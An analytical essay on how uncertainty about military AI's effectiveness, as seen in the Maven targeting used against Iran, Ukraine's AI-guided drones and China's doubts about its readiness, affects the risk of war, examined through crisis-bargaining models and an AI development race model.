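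By July the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the former US official Steven Feldstein, who thinks that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory." Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do. The war might have gone worse without Maven, so the failure to win doesn't show that the software was useless.

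### What comparison would be needed

To find out what AI contributed, the Pentagon would have to compare the campaign with one in which the same forces fought the same enemy without AI. The published comparisons are with the past instead, and the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the early campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Neither figure separates AI from other changes since 2003, such as better satellites and the help of the Israeli air force.

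An army exercise provides a more useful comparison. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of that saving in labour probably comes from Maven. But the comparison is between an exercise and a real war two decades earlier, and it measures how well the staff handled targets rather than what the strikes achieved.

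The Pentagon could run a better test in peacetime. It could randomly assign planning staffs to work with or without AI, have each staff fight the same skilled opposing team, and compare how often the two groups won. If staffs without AI won half the time and those with it won 60% of the time, the Pentagon would need roughly 400 exercises for each group to be fairly confident of detecting the difference.

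Comparing results before and after a system's arrival is cheaper but less reliable. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased the harm with or without AI. More than half of the early software's detections were also wrong, according to an account in Lawfare, so the results are weak evidence about the much better version that the military used in 2026.

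Commanders' impressions have the same problem. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that claim from the head of the US Air Force's special operations command. He may well be right, and he has seen evidence that the public hasn't. But to know how many aircraft the tool saved, he would need a good estimate of how many would have been lost without it.

### Why Iran says little about a war with China

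Even without AI, the United States had a huge advantage over Iran and would probably have hit thousands of targets. The success of the strikes is therefore weak evidence of how well Maven works, and weaker evidence of how well it would work against a country like China.

Maven relies on a steady flow of data from satellites, drones and other sensors. In a war with China, the United States could expect attacks on its satellites, its communications links and the computers that run Maven. China could also build decoys to fool Maven's image recognition. Chinese missiles could hit the air bases and ships used to launch US strikes, and the US might run short of aircraft and bombs while many targets remained.

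The software may also be different by then. During 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. The Pentagon has since approved models from several other companies for its most secret networks. Even without that dispute, the 30-day rule means that the Pentagon will usually soon replace a model that has a combat record with one that has none.

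American officers learned things in Iran that should carry over, such as how to run a large targeting staff with AI and where mistakes get through. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian harm, who stresses that a military can learn this only if it checks the effects of its strikes.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine should provide much better evidence. Both sides are capable and adapt quickly, and they launch enough drones for good statistics.

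A pilot normally flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera over a radio link. The link often fails just before the drone reaches its target, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped too low for the signal to reach it. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and the software steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures are based on research among people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, not on a controlled trial.

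Other estimates of the success rate of ordinary drones are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 20% to 40% of Ukraine's small attack drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, found by his own count that 43% of flights hit their target. The figure fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions that his team had turned down because of weather, jamming or technical faults.

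How useful the AI looks depends heavily on the baseline. If AI-guided drones hit 75% of the time, they are five times as effective as drones that hit 15% of the time, but less than twice as effective as those in Jajcay's unit. It also matters which flights the 75% includes. Suppose half of all AI-guided drones get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 80% of those hit it. The manufacturer could report an 80% success rate, while the unit flying the drones would see 40% of its flights hit a target.

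People with something to sell are among the main sources of information about drones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded a company that makes AI-enabled drones. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports his view that the war has produced one of history's largest revolutions in military affairs. He may be right, but an army would want its own figures before relying on his claim.

Jamming can change hit rates quickly. The clearest example is the American Excalibur artillery shell, which relies on satellite navigation rather than AI. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, only 6% did. Accuracy can also improve despite jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian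 Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's bombs improved in 2026, apparently because of better satellite navigation equipment.

AI guidance helps most when jamming is heavy, because ordinary drones do fairly well without jamming. But an army can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. AI guidance might add only a little for a unit that could use cable drones instead, but it could add a lot for one attacking targets beyond the cable's reach.

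The effect on the war as a whole is harder to determine. 24 Канал's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from June, credited new jam-resistant drones with turning the war in Ukraine's favour. The drones may have helped a lot, but Ukraine's results also depended on how many soldiers and shells each side had. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia has AI-guided drones as well. If both sides' drones improve by the same amount, more people may die on each side without either getting closer to winning.

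Ukraine could measure the effect of AI on hit rates fairly cheaply by fitting the guidance software to a random half of a unit's drones and recording the result of every launch, including failures. Its armed forces already collect video of successful strikes, partly because units earn points for these strikes that they can exchange for new equipment. This gives them good records of hits, but pilots have less reason to record misses carefully. Commanders may also be reluctant to give half their pilots drones they believe are worse.

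### China's doubts about itself

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Chinese leaders know this is a problem, and official newspapers have for years complained of a "peace disease" among troops who have grown used to not fighting. Another standard complaint, the "five incapables," is that some officers can't judge a situation, understand what their superiors want, make decisions, deploy their troops or deal with surprises. China's 2019 defence white paper said the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

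Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who has studied the PLA for decades, collected many of these criticisms in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). He argued that they are meant mainly for a Chinese audience, which makes them more believable than statements meant to impress or mislead foreigners. But Party leaders also use them to demand harder training, and they repeat the same slogans for years, so it's difficult to tell from them whether the PLA is improving. Most of the criticisms also concern officers and training rather than AI.

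Chinese researchers have written more directly about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which experts worried about the PLA's data, its sensors and communications networks, and its ability to test AI systems properly. Chinese AI models have improved greatly since many of these articles came out, but better models don't solve the testing problem, and they may make it harder if the PLA starts using AI for more complicated jobs.

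A military without recent wars has to train and test its AI mostly on data from exercises. If the same commanders design the exercises and get promoted for doing well in them, the data may make the system look better than it is. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of combat data as an American advantage, but most of that data comes from Iraq, Afghanistan and similar wars, where the enemy had no modern air force and little ability to jam communications. It would be more useful for recognising pickup trucks than for recognising Chinese destroyers that are trying to hide.

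Corruption could make it even harder for leaders to know how well their weapons work. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to US intelligence, corruption in China's missile force had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that's true, Chinese leaders didn't know about a problem that a simple inspection could have found. A supplier that exaggerates what its software can do would be harder to catch.

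### What the militaries probably don't know themselves

Outsiders can't see most test results, so they can easily mistake the military's secrecy for ignorance. The Pentagon surely knows more about Maven's error rate than it has published, because it has the strike records and the images. It's much less likely to know how the war would have gone without Maven, because that would require a comparison that is very hard to make during a war.

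| Country | What is public | What outsiders don't know, but the military probably does | What the military probably doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strike counts in Iran, use of Maven, cuts to the test office | Maven's error rates, time saved per strike, results of secret exercises | How the Iran campaign would have gone without AI, and what AI would add against China |
| Ukraine | Rough hit rates from researchers and individual units | Confirmed hits by type of drone and by unit | How much AI guidance has changed the course of the war |
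| Russia | That it uses AI-guided drones | Its hit rates and losses | Whether what works against Ukraine would work against NATO |
| China | General doubts about readiness, and researchers' worries about data and testing | Results of its own tests and exercises | How its AI and its officers would do in combat, and perhaps how honest its test reports are |

The last column is partly a guess, since a military could have run better studies than anyone outside knows about. But no study by one side could settle how American and Chinese AI would do against each other, because neither side has seen the other's secret test results or best countermeasures. Both have watched the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and could reasonably draw different conclusions about what AI contributed.

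## Does not knowing one's own strength cause war by itself?

Neither the United States nor China knows what AI would add in a war between them. In the basic bargaining model, this uncertainty doesn't cause war by itself. If two unsure states hold the same beliefs and know that they do, they can reach a deal as easily as two states that know exactly how strong they are.

### When both sides know equally little

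Suppose A has rebuilt its army around drone software that nobody has used in a war. A's chance of winning, p, is 0.7 if the software works and 0.3 if it fails. A and B both think these two cases are equally likely, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

A's overall chance of winning is the average, 0.5. War is worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pie. The range would be the same if both knew that p was 0.5. For any shared belief about p, the range runs from the average of p minus A's cost to the average of p plus B's cost. If AI also makes the costs uncertain, the average costs replace the known ones.

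Neither side knows whether the software works, so neither has a reason to turn down an even split. Someone who did know would think the split was a mistake, because A could get at least 0.6 if the software works, and B needn't let A have more than 0.4 if it fails.

Shared ignorance also removes the gamble that led to war in Fearon's example, where A had to guess how much it could demand because only B knew B's costs. Here B knows nothing that A doesn't, so A can work out that B will accept any demand below 0.6, and can demand slightly less than that without risking war.

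This works only if the two sides hold the same beliefs. If A thinks the software has an 80% chance of working and B thinks it has a 20% chance, A puts p at 0.62 and B puts it at 0.38. As in the earlier example of mutual optimism, no deal satisfies both. If both had known that p was between 0.45 and 0.55, they could not have disagreed enough to rule out a deal. Here the disagreement can cause war, and uncertainty about A's strength only makes a disagreement that large possible.

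### Risk aversion and unknown odds

In a war that one side wins outright, ordinary risk aversion doesn't make leaders more careful when they don't know p. A ends up with either the whole pie or nothing. If p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, A has a 50% chance of each, the same gamble as when p is known to be 0.5.

For example, suppose A values a share of the pie at the square root of its size. Half the pie is then worth about 0.71 to A, while an even chance of the whole pie is worth only 0.5, so A is risk-averse. If fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.1 on this scale, war is worth 0.4, and A would settle for 0.16 of the pie. Risk aversion makes A much more willing to compromise, but the effect would be the same if A knew that p was 0.5.

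Real wars often end with each side holding part of what it wanted. If A's strength determined the size of its share, A would get 0.5 for certain when it knew its strength and either 0.3 or 0.7 when it didn't. Not knowing would then add some risk, but in the square-root example this would only lower A's minimum from about 0.37 to 0.35.

Ambiguity aversion, disliking a gamble because its odds are unknown, can have a much larger effect. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on, even though they have no reason to think the second favours either colour.

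In the drone example, a very ambiguity-averse state might plan for its own worst case. A would assume that the software fails and B would assume that it works, so each would value war at 0.2. The bargaining range would then run from 0.2 to 0.8, three times as wide as before. If the states were less ambiguity-averse and each gave its worst case a weight of three quarters instead of a half, the range would run from 0.3 to 0.7.

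A wider bargaining range makes it less likely that a clumsy demand will cause a war. But it doesn't determine who gets what, so a state that is good at making threats could use it to get a very favourable deal.

Leaders may not be ambiguity averse. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments in 2015 and found that people often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely or when they face losses. A government that expects to lose power might be in that position. If both sides planned for their best case, A would demand at least 0.6 and B would refuse to let A have more than 0.4, so they would fight.

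### Holding back software that nobody can validate

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that uncertainty about AI could make governments more careful. He points out that militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates, so both have good reason to hold back software they can't fully validate, especially anything connected to nuclear weapons. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says this concern is one of the main obstacles to the American military's use of AI.

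This caution can last too long. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, but he thinks a "trust gap" may follow, in which the technology works better than they believe. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

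Most of his argument is about whether to put AI into service, particularly in nuclear systems, rather than whether to go to war. A state that doesn't deploy its new software may be just as willing to fight with its older weapons, and it probably knows better how well they work. The Pentagon's plan to deploy new models within 30 days of release also suggests that militaries aren't always so cautious.

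One part of the article does concern a decision to attack. Some analysts worry that AI could help a state find and destroy all of an enemy's mobile nuclear missile launchers in a surprise attack. Horowitz replies that the attacker would have to track every launcher at once, send the locations to its own forces and hit the launchers before they moved. He expects an attacker to hesitate because so much could go wrong.

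Suppose there are 20 launchers, and the attacker thinks its chance of hitting each one is between 90% and 99%. If the hits are independent, its chance of destroying all 20 is between 12% and 82%, so a small uncertainty about the software creates a large uncertainty about the attack. Even the higher figure leaves nearly a one in five chance of nuclear retaliation, so a leader who isn't averse to ambiguity could still decide against attacking.

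Horowitz says there isn't enough evidence yet to settle how AI will affect the risk of nuclear war. He expects some countries to be more cautious with AI than others. A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might accept more risk from AI to respond faster.

### China's doubts about invading Taiwan

China may be a real case of doubt leading to caution. In February 2023, CIA director William Burns said in a television interview that President Xi Jinping had instructed his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. He added that Xi and his military leaders "have doubts today about whether they could accomplish that invasion," according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2023). Burns thought Russia's experience in Ukraine had probably reinforced those doubts.

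Later American assessments are similar. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies reported that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and that its officials thought an invasion would "carry a high risk of failure," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The sources said this was mainly because an anti-corruption campaign had delayed the military's preparations and China's leaders wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One official suggested that Chinese officers were themselves dissatisfied with their readiness.

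Corruption gives Xi reason to doubt what his officers tell him. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026) lists falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the problems that could weaken China's military in a war. But the military may still be improving. In December 2025, the Pentagon found that China was still making progress towards its 2027 goal despite the purges (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*).

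These assessments fit the argument that doubt leads to caution, but support it only weakly. A leader who doubts that an invasion would succeed may not know the chance of success, or may be fairly sure it's low. The phrase "a high risk of failure" sounds more like the second. In the model, a state that puts its chance of winning at 0.3 won't fight to overturn an even split, however certain it is of that figure. China also has other reasons to wait, and none of these assessments depends on doubts about AI in particular.

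### Ignorance in a race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found a case in which not knowing one's own ability is safer than knowing it. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

Each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

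When two fully hostile teams have µ equal to 1 and neither knows its own ability or its rival's, they choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s, the chance that the team's AI works, so the gain is 0.01 × s. But lowering safety also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

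If each team knows its own ability, it chooses a safety level of half that ability. A weak team knows that it can win only by cutting corners. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, so every other team takes more risk than it would if it didn't know its own ability. The risk of disaster rises to 67%.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

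| Situation | Neither team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Full enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to this kind of ignorance, because they knew how much money and expertise they had but not how hard it would be to build powerful AI. A defence ministry today might know how much it has spent on military AI but not how much that AI would help in a war.

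The race differs from war in two ways, however. The teams can't agree to divide the prize, so a weak team can only take more risks, whereas a state in the bargaining model that learns it is weak can accept a smaller share. Two states that both know p can therefore keep the peace as easily as two that don't, while in the race the risk of disaster is higher when the teams have full information. The disaster in the race is also an accident, whereas a state chooses to go to war.

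The model is probably more useful for predicting how carefully states will test military AI. A state that knew it was behind might cut its testing to catch up. It would then know less about its own strength when a crisis came.

### Fighting to find out

Two states that share the same ignorance may not stay ignorant, because one can start a small fight to test its weapons. Suppose A uses its drones in a border raid, and both sides learn from it whether p is 0.3 or 0.7. If they then settle in the middle of the new bargaining range, A gets 0.7 when the software works and 0.3 when it fails. That averages 0.5, the same as before the raid, so A is worse off by whatever it used up or lost in the raid.

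The raid makes more sense if A expects to keep what it has even if the software fails. Suppose the two sides each hold half of the pie, and A believes that B's government wouldn't demand more even if it found that A was weak. A then gets 0.7 if the software works and 0.5 if it fails, or 0.6 on average. The raid is worthwhile if A's losses in carrying it out are less than 0.1 and it doesn't grow into a larger war.

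CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes war games that provide some evidence of this kind of probing. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security played a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers gave a random half of the players an estimate of how much the rival used AI and told the others that this was unknown. Everything else was the same.

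In the first round, the average level of escalation didn't differ significantly between the groups. But players who didn't know about the rival's AI chose medium-strength moves 60% of the time, partly to test what the rival could do, compared with 36% for players who did know. The players who didn't know also hit back harder after the rival launched large conventional strikes. This was a small experiment in which the rival followed a script, and the players were unsure about the rival's AI rather than their own. Still, it suggests that people who are uncertain about AI may test it in a crisis, which could be dangerous.

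### When the defender is unsure

Doubts about an attacker's AI may make the attacker less willing to attack, but doubts about the defender's AI can make it more willing. Suppose A holds 0.25 of the pie and is thinking of attacking B to get more. A's chance of winning is 0.5 if B's new AI air defences fail and 0.3 if they work, and A would lose 0.1 by fighting in either case.

If both sides knew the defences worked, war would be worth 0.2 to A, less than it already has. If both think the defences have an even chance of working, A's chance of winning is 0.4 and war is worth 0.3 to A, which gives it a reason to attack. B could still keep the peace by offering A another 0.05, but governments often find it very hard to give up territory.

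An ambiguity-averse defender might offer much more than that. If A and B had an even split in the earlier drone example, and B planned for its worst case, B would give up 0.3 of its 0.5 rather than fight. This would avoid a war, but at B's expense. B's caution could also tempt A to ask for too much. If A demanded 0.75 because it thought B was planning for the worst, but B was going by the average, B would fight.

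### Fear of getting weaker

A state may also fight because it expects to be weaker later and can't trust its rival to keep a deal (the commitment problem). If A's chance of winning is 0.5 today but will fall to 0.3 when B's AI improves, fighting now is worth 0.4 to A, while a later deal would give it between 0.2 and 0.4. Unless B can compensate A before the change, A may prefer to fight now.

Here the danger comes from A's expected decline rather than from uncertainty. If A's future chance of winning were equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, it would still average 0.5, and A would have no reason to hurry unless A were ambiguity averse.

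Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, can make states cautious about an untested weapon today, but in this situation it could also make them afraid to wait. Suppose both sides know that p is 0.5 today, but AI will change it to either 0.3 or 0.7, and neither trusts the other to keep to an old deal afterwards. If they expect to settle in the middle of the new bargaining range, each side's worst case from waiting is a share of 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 that war today is worth to each. Two states that plan for the worst might therefore both prefer to fight now, even though a lasting even split would be better for both.

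Burns described a similar fear of waiting in Russia, but without the doubt about its own strength. By the autumn of 2021, he said, Vladimir Putin had convinced himself that his "strategic window was closing" to control Ukraine. Putin also believed that his modernised army could win quickly.

China's leaders have more reason to wait if they expect their forces to improve and still hope to gain Taiwan without a war. But The Straits Times reports that US officials see a greater risk from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth presidential term in a row. China's leaders might then see less to gain from waiting, even if they still doubted their military.

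## What happens when each side has its own uncertain estimate?

Two states that know equally little about a new weapon can still agree on a deal. They may fail to agree once each runs its own test and keeps the result secret, even if both read their results correctly.

### Two flattering tests

In the drone example, p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, depending on whether A's software works, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose A flies the drones in a secret exercise, while B secretly simulates them against its jammers. Each test's result is either "works" or "fails" and is right with probability q. An error in one test doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

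Suppose q is 0.8. If A's exercise goes well, A thinks there is an 80% chance that the software works, so it puts p at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and won't accept less than 0.52. If the drones also fail in B's simulation, B puts p at 0.38 and won't let A have more than 0.48, so no division satisfies both sides.

For this to happen, one test must be right and the other wrong. If the software works, A's test has to be right and B's wrong, which has a chance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance is the same if the software fails.

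If the two sides compared their test results, the results would cancel out, because the tests are equally reliable and point in opposite directions. Both sides would return to an estimate of p = 0.5 and would accept any deal between 0.4 and 0.6. The bargaining range disappears only because neither side has seen the other's result.

In general, the least A will accept after a good test is 0.2 + 0.4q, and the most B will give after a result in its own favour is 0.8 − 0.4q. A's minimum exceeds B's maximum only when q is above 0.75.

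| How often each test is right | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Chance of two flattering results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 24% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1% |

Most of the risk comes from tests that are just accurate enough to act on. Poor tests often contradict each other, but they do no harm if each side discounts them properly. At 60% accuracy, for example, neither side's estimate moves far from 0.5, and a range of 0.44 to 0.56 remains. Excellent tests almost never contradict each other.

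Here q is the chance that a test correctly predicts what would happen in a war. It may be low even for software with excellent scores. A state that knows q is low will hardly change its demands after a test, but a state that trusts the test too much will.

The cut-off also depends on the costs of war. If unmanned vehicles halved both sides' costs to 0.05, tests that were right more than 62.5% of the time would open the gap.

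### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

This simple account leaves out what A can learn from B's refusal to accept an even split. B would be unlikely to prefer fighting if its own simulation had shown the drones working, so its refusal is evidence that the simulation showed them failing. A should therefore lower its estimate of its own strength.

Bidders in auctions face a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one with the most optimistic geologists tends to bid the most. Winning is therefore evidence that the company overestimated the oil, and a careful company allows for this before it bids.

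Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states. They began with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice's 4 beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob won't agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, her 4 can't win. The same is true of Bob's 4, so neither plays a 4. A 5 could then meet only another 5 or a 6, so neither plays a 5. Two 6s would tie and both players would lose the fee, so nobody ever plays, whatever they roll.

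Suppose A and B can have an even split, and war breaks out only if both refuse it. If A went only by its own good test, it would refuse, because war would seem to be worth 0.52. But A's refusal matters only if B also refuses, and B would refuse only if its simulation had gone against the drones. In that case p is 0.5 and war is worth only 0.4 to A. A therefore accepts, and so does B by the same reasoning, so there is no war in any of the 16% of cases.

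Fey and Ramsay proved this for a large class of games, under several conditions:

- The two sides share a common prior and draw the right conclusions from what they see.
- Both know when war is about to happen.
- War happens only if both choose it. Either can have a settlement instead, and its terms don't depend on who backed down.

The proof averages over all the cases in which war would break out. In those cases, each side's estimated chance of winning must on average exceed its share of the settlement by at least its cost of fighting. The two sides' average chances of winning would therefore have to add up to more than 1, but they add up to exactly 1 because one side wins each war and the other loses.

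Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders are irrational in certain ways, such as sometimes ignoring bad news or failing to notice what a lack of news implies. It can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that don't come from differences in evidence.

### Starting a war alone

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) accepts Fey and Ramsay's mathematics but disputes their assumption that war needs both sides' consent. Under that assumption, either side can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched states would each lose 0.25 in a war, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The state with 0.2 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's setting its opponent can prevent war by choosing the settlement, whereas a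 real state in that position could attack anyway.

They also argue that bargaining in a crisis is unlike a bet or a trade. Someone who agrees to a bet probably has favorable information, since a person with a bad roll gains nothing by agreeing. But a weak state may stand firm because it hopes the other side will give way. Standing firm is therefore much weaker evidence of strength, and the chain of reasoning in the dice game does not apply.

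Slantchev and Tarar instead use the ordinary bargaining model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose A knows whether its software works and B doesn't. B can offer 0.6, which A will always accept, or 0.2, which A will accept only if the software fails. By their formula, B does better with the low offer unless it thinks the software has more than a two-thirds chance of working. At even odds, B offers 0.2 and there is a 50% chance of war. Slantchev and Tarar attribute such a war to mutual optimism, because A has working software and B thinks the chance of that is below two thirds.

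Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models like this. Once A refuses, B knows that the software works and would raise its offer to 0.6, but it can't do so in the model. If the two governments could communicate, at least one of them would want to.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that if there are more than two possible levels of strength, B may still be hopeful after a refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also point out that if B could always stop a war by making one more offer, A's refusals would not threaten B, so B could keep making bad offers forever.

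Both arguments apply to the example with two secret tests. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight over. In one equilibrium of this game, A demands just under 0.78 if its exercise went well and 0.42 if it went badly. B can therefore tell from the demand how A's exercise went:

- If A demands 0.78 and the drones also worked in B's simulation, B puts p at 0.68 and accepts.
- If A demands 0.78 but the drones failed in B's simulation, B realises that the results cancel out and raises its estimate of p from 0.38 to 0.5. It would now give A as much as 0.6, but 0.78 is still too much, so it fights.

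War occurs in exactly the same 16% of cases as in the simple account, even though both sides have drawn the right conclusions. A takes the risk because the high demand brings it 0.66 on average, and it could get at most 0.6 without risking war. If A's exercise went badly, the high demand would bring it slightly less than asking for 0.42, because B's simulation probably went badly for the drones too.

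Once B has refused, A can also work out that the results conflict. Both sides now put p at 0.5, and both would prefer an even split to the war they are about to fight. Fey and Ramsay are right that a war can start without the two sides disagreeing about who will win. But if B expected A to settle for 0.5 after a refusal, B would refuse 0.78 even when its own simulation had shown the drones working. So A can get 0.78 only if refusing it carries a real risk of war, as Slantchev and Tarar argue.

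In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) examined models in which either side can start a war alone, and found that optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of war. Suppose A and B each hold half of the pie and can't bargain, and each attacks whenever its own test result is favorable. War then breaks out in 84% of cases, but both results are favorable in only 16% of cases. Fey and Ramsay compare this to two students who share an office. If both are there and the light is on, it doesn't follow that both were needed to turn it on.

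They also object that B has no private evidence in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so it is optimistic only that A will accept a low offer. Fey and Ramsay even found cases in which war happens although neither side's own evidence favours it. A's decision to attack makes a difference only if B isn't attacking. In the drone example, B not attacking would mean that its simulation had also shown the drones working, so A should decide whether to attack as though p were 0.68 rather than 0.62.

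Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem shows that conflicting evidence isn't enough to cause war if either side can secure a reasonable settlement at the last moment. Slantchev and Tarar show that it can be enough when a state can attack alone and has to risk war to get a better deal, which describes most crises much better. Neither side of the dispute measured how often this happens. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call the cause mutual optimism, which matters little to a state with a secret AI test because the test can lead to war either way. The risk depends on how the two states bargain as well as on how far apart their estimates are.

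The inferences get harder still when a state could have several reasons for standing firm. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models two states that are unsure of each other's strength and willingness to bear the costs of war. The stronger state hopes its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker one hopes to survive that battle and outlast an enemy that tires of fighting. The paper's main example is the Pacific War of 1941–45.

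In the drone example, suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's leaders would lose power if they compromised, and so would fight regardless of their simulation's result. A therefore learns very little about the drones when B refuses an even split. A's estimate falls only from 0.62 to 0.61, so A refuses the split too.

### Why the two sides don't just compare results

A mediator could ask both sides for their results and divide the pie based on them. A would get 0.68 if both reported that the drones worked, 0.32 if both reported that they failed, and 0.5 if the reports conflicted. If A's exercise went badly, A would get 0.38 on average by reporting honestly, but 0.56 by falsely reporting success. B has the same reason to lie, so the mediator can't rely on either report.

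States can sometimes prove what they know. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives an example from the 1759 siege of Fort Niagara, when the British let the French commander meet captured officers from the defeated relief force. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. A report on tests of a military AI system is less convincing than a captured officer or a signed treaty, because the state that shows the report also designed the tests.

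A state may also want its rival to be uncertain about its strength. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start without private information and choose how much to invest in their militaries before they bargain. Each has reason to hide its exact strength, even though doing so creates a risk of war.

### Why uncertainty about strength is the harder kind

*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) showed that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace between states with private information about their strength if the costs of war are low enough. The result assumes that both sides know the costs of war and share a common prior, that one side's information is unrelated to the other's, and that either side can reject a deal after considering what the offer reveals.

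Whether any procedure can guarantee peace depends on how far apart the two sides' estimates of p are when each is most confident of winning. This gap is A's estimate when its evidence is as favorable to A as possible, minus B's estimate when its evidence is as favorable to B as possible. If the gap is larger than the combined costs of war, no procedure can guarantee peace. If it is smaller, at least one procedure can, though others may still fail.

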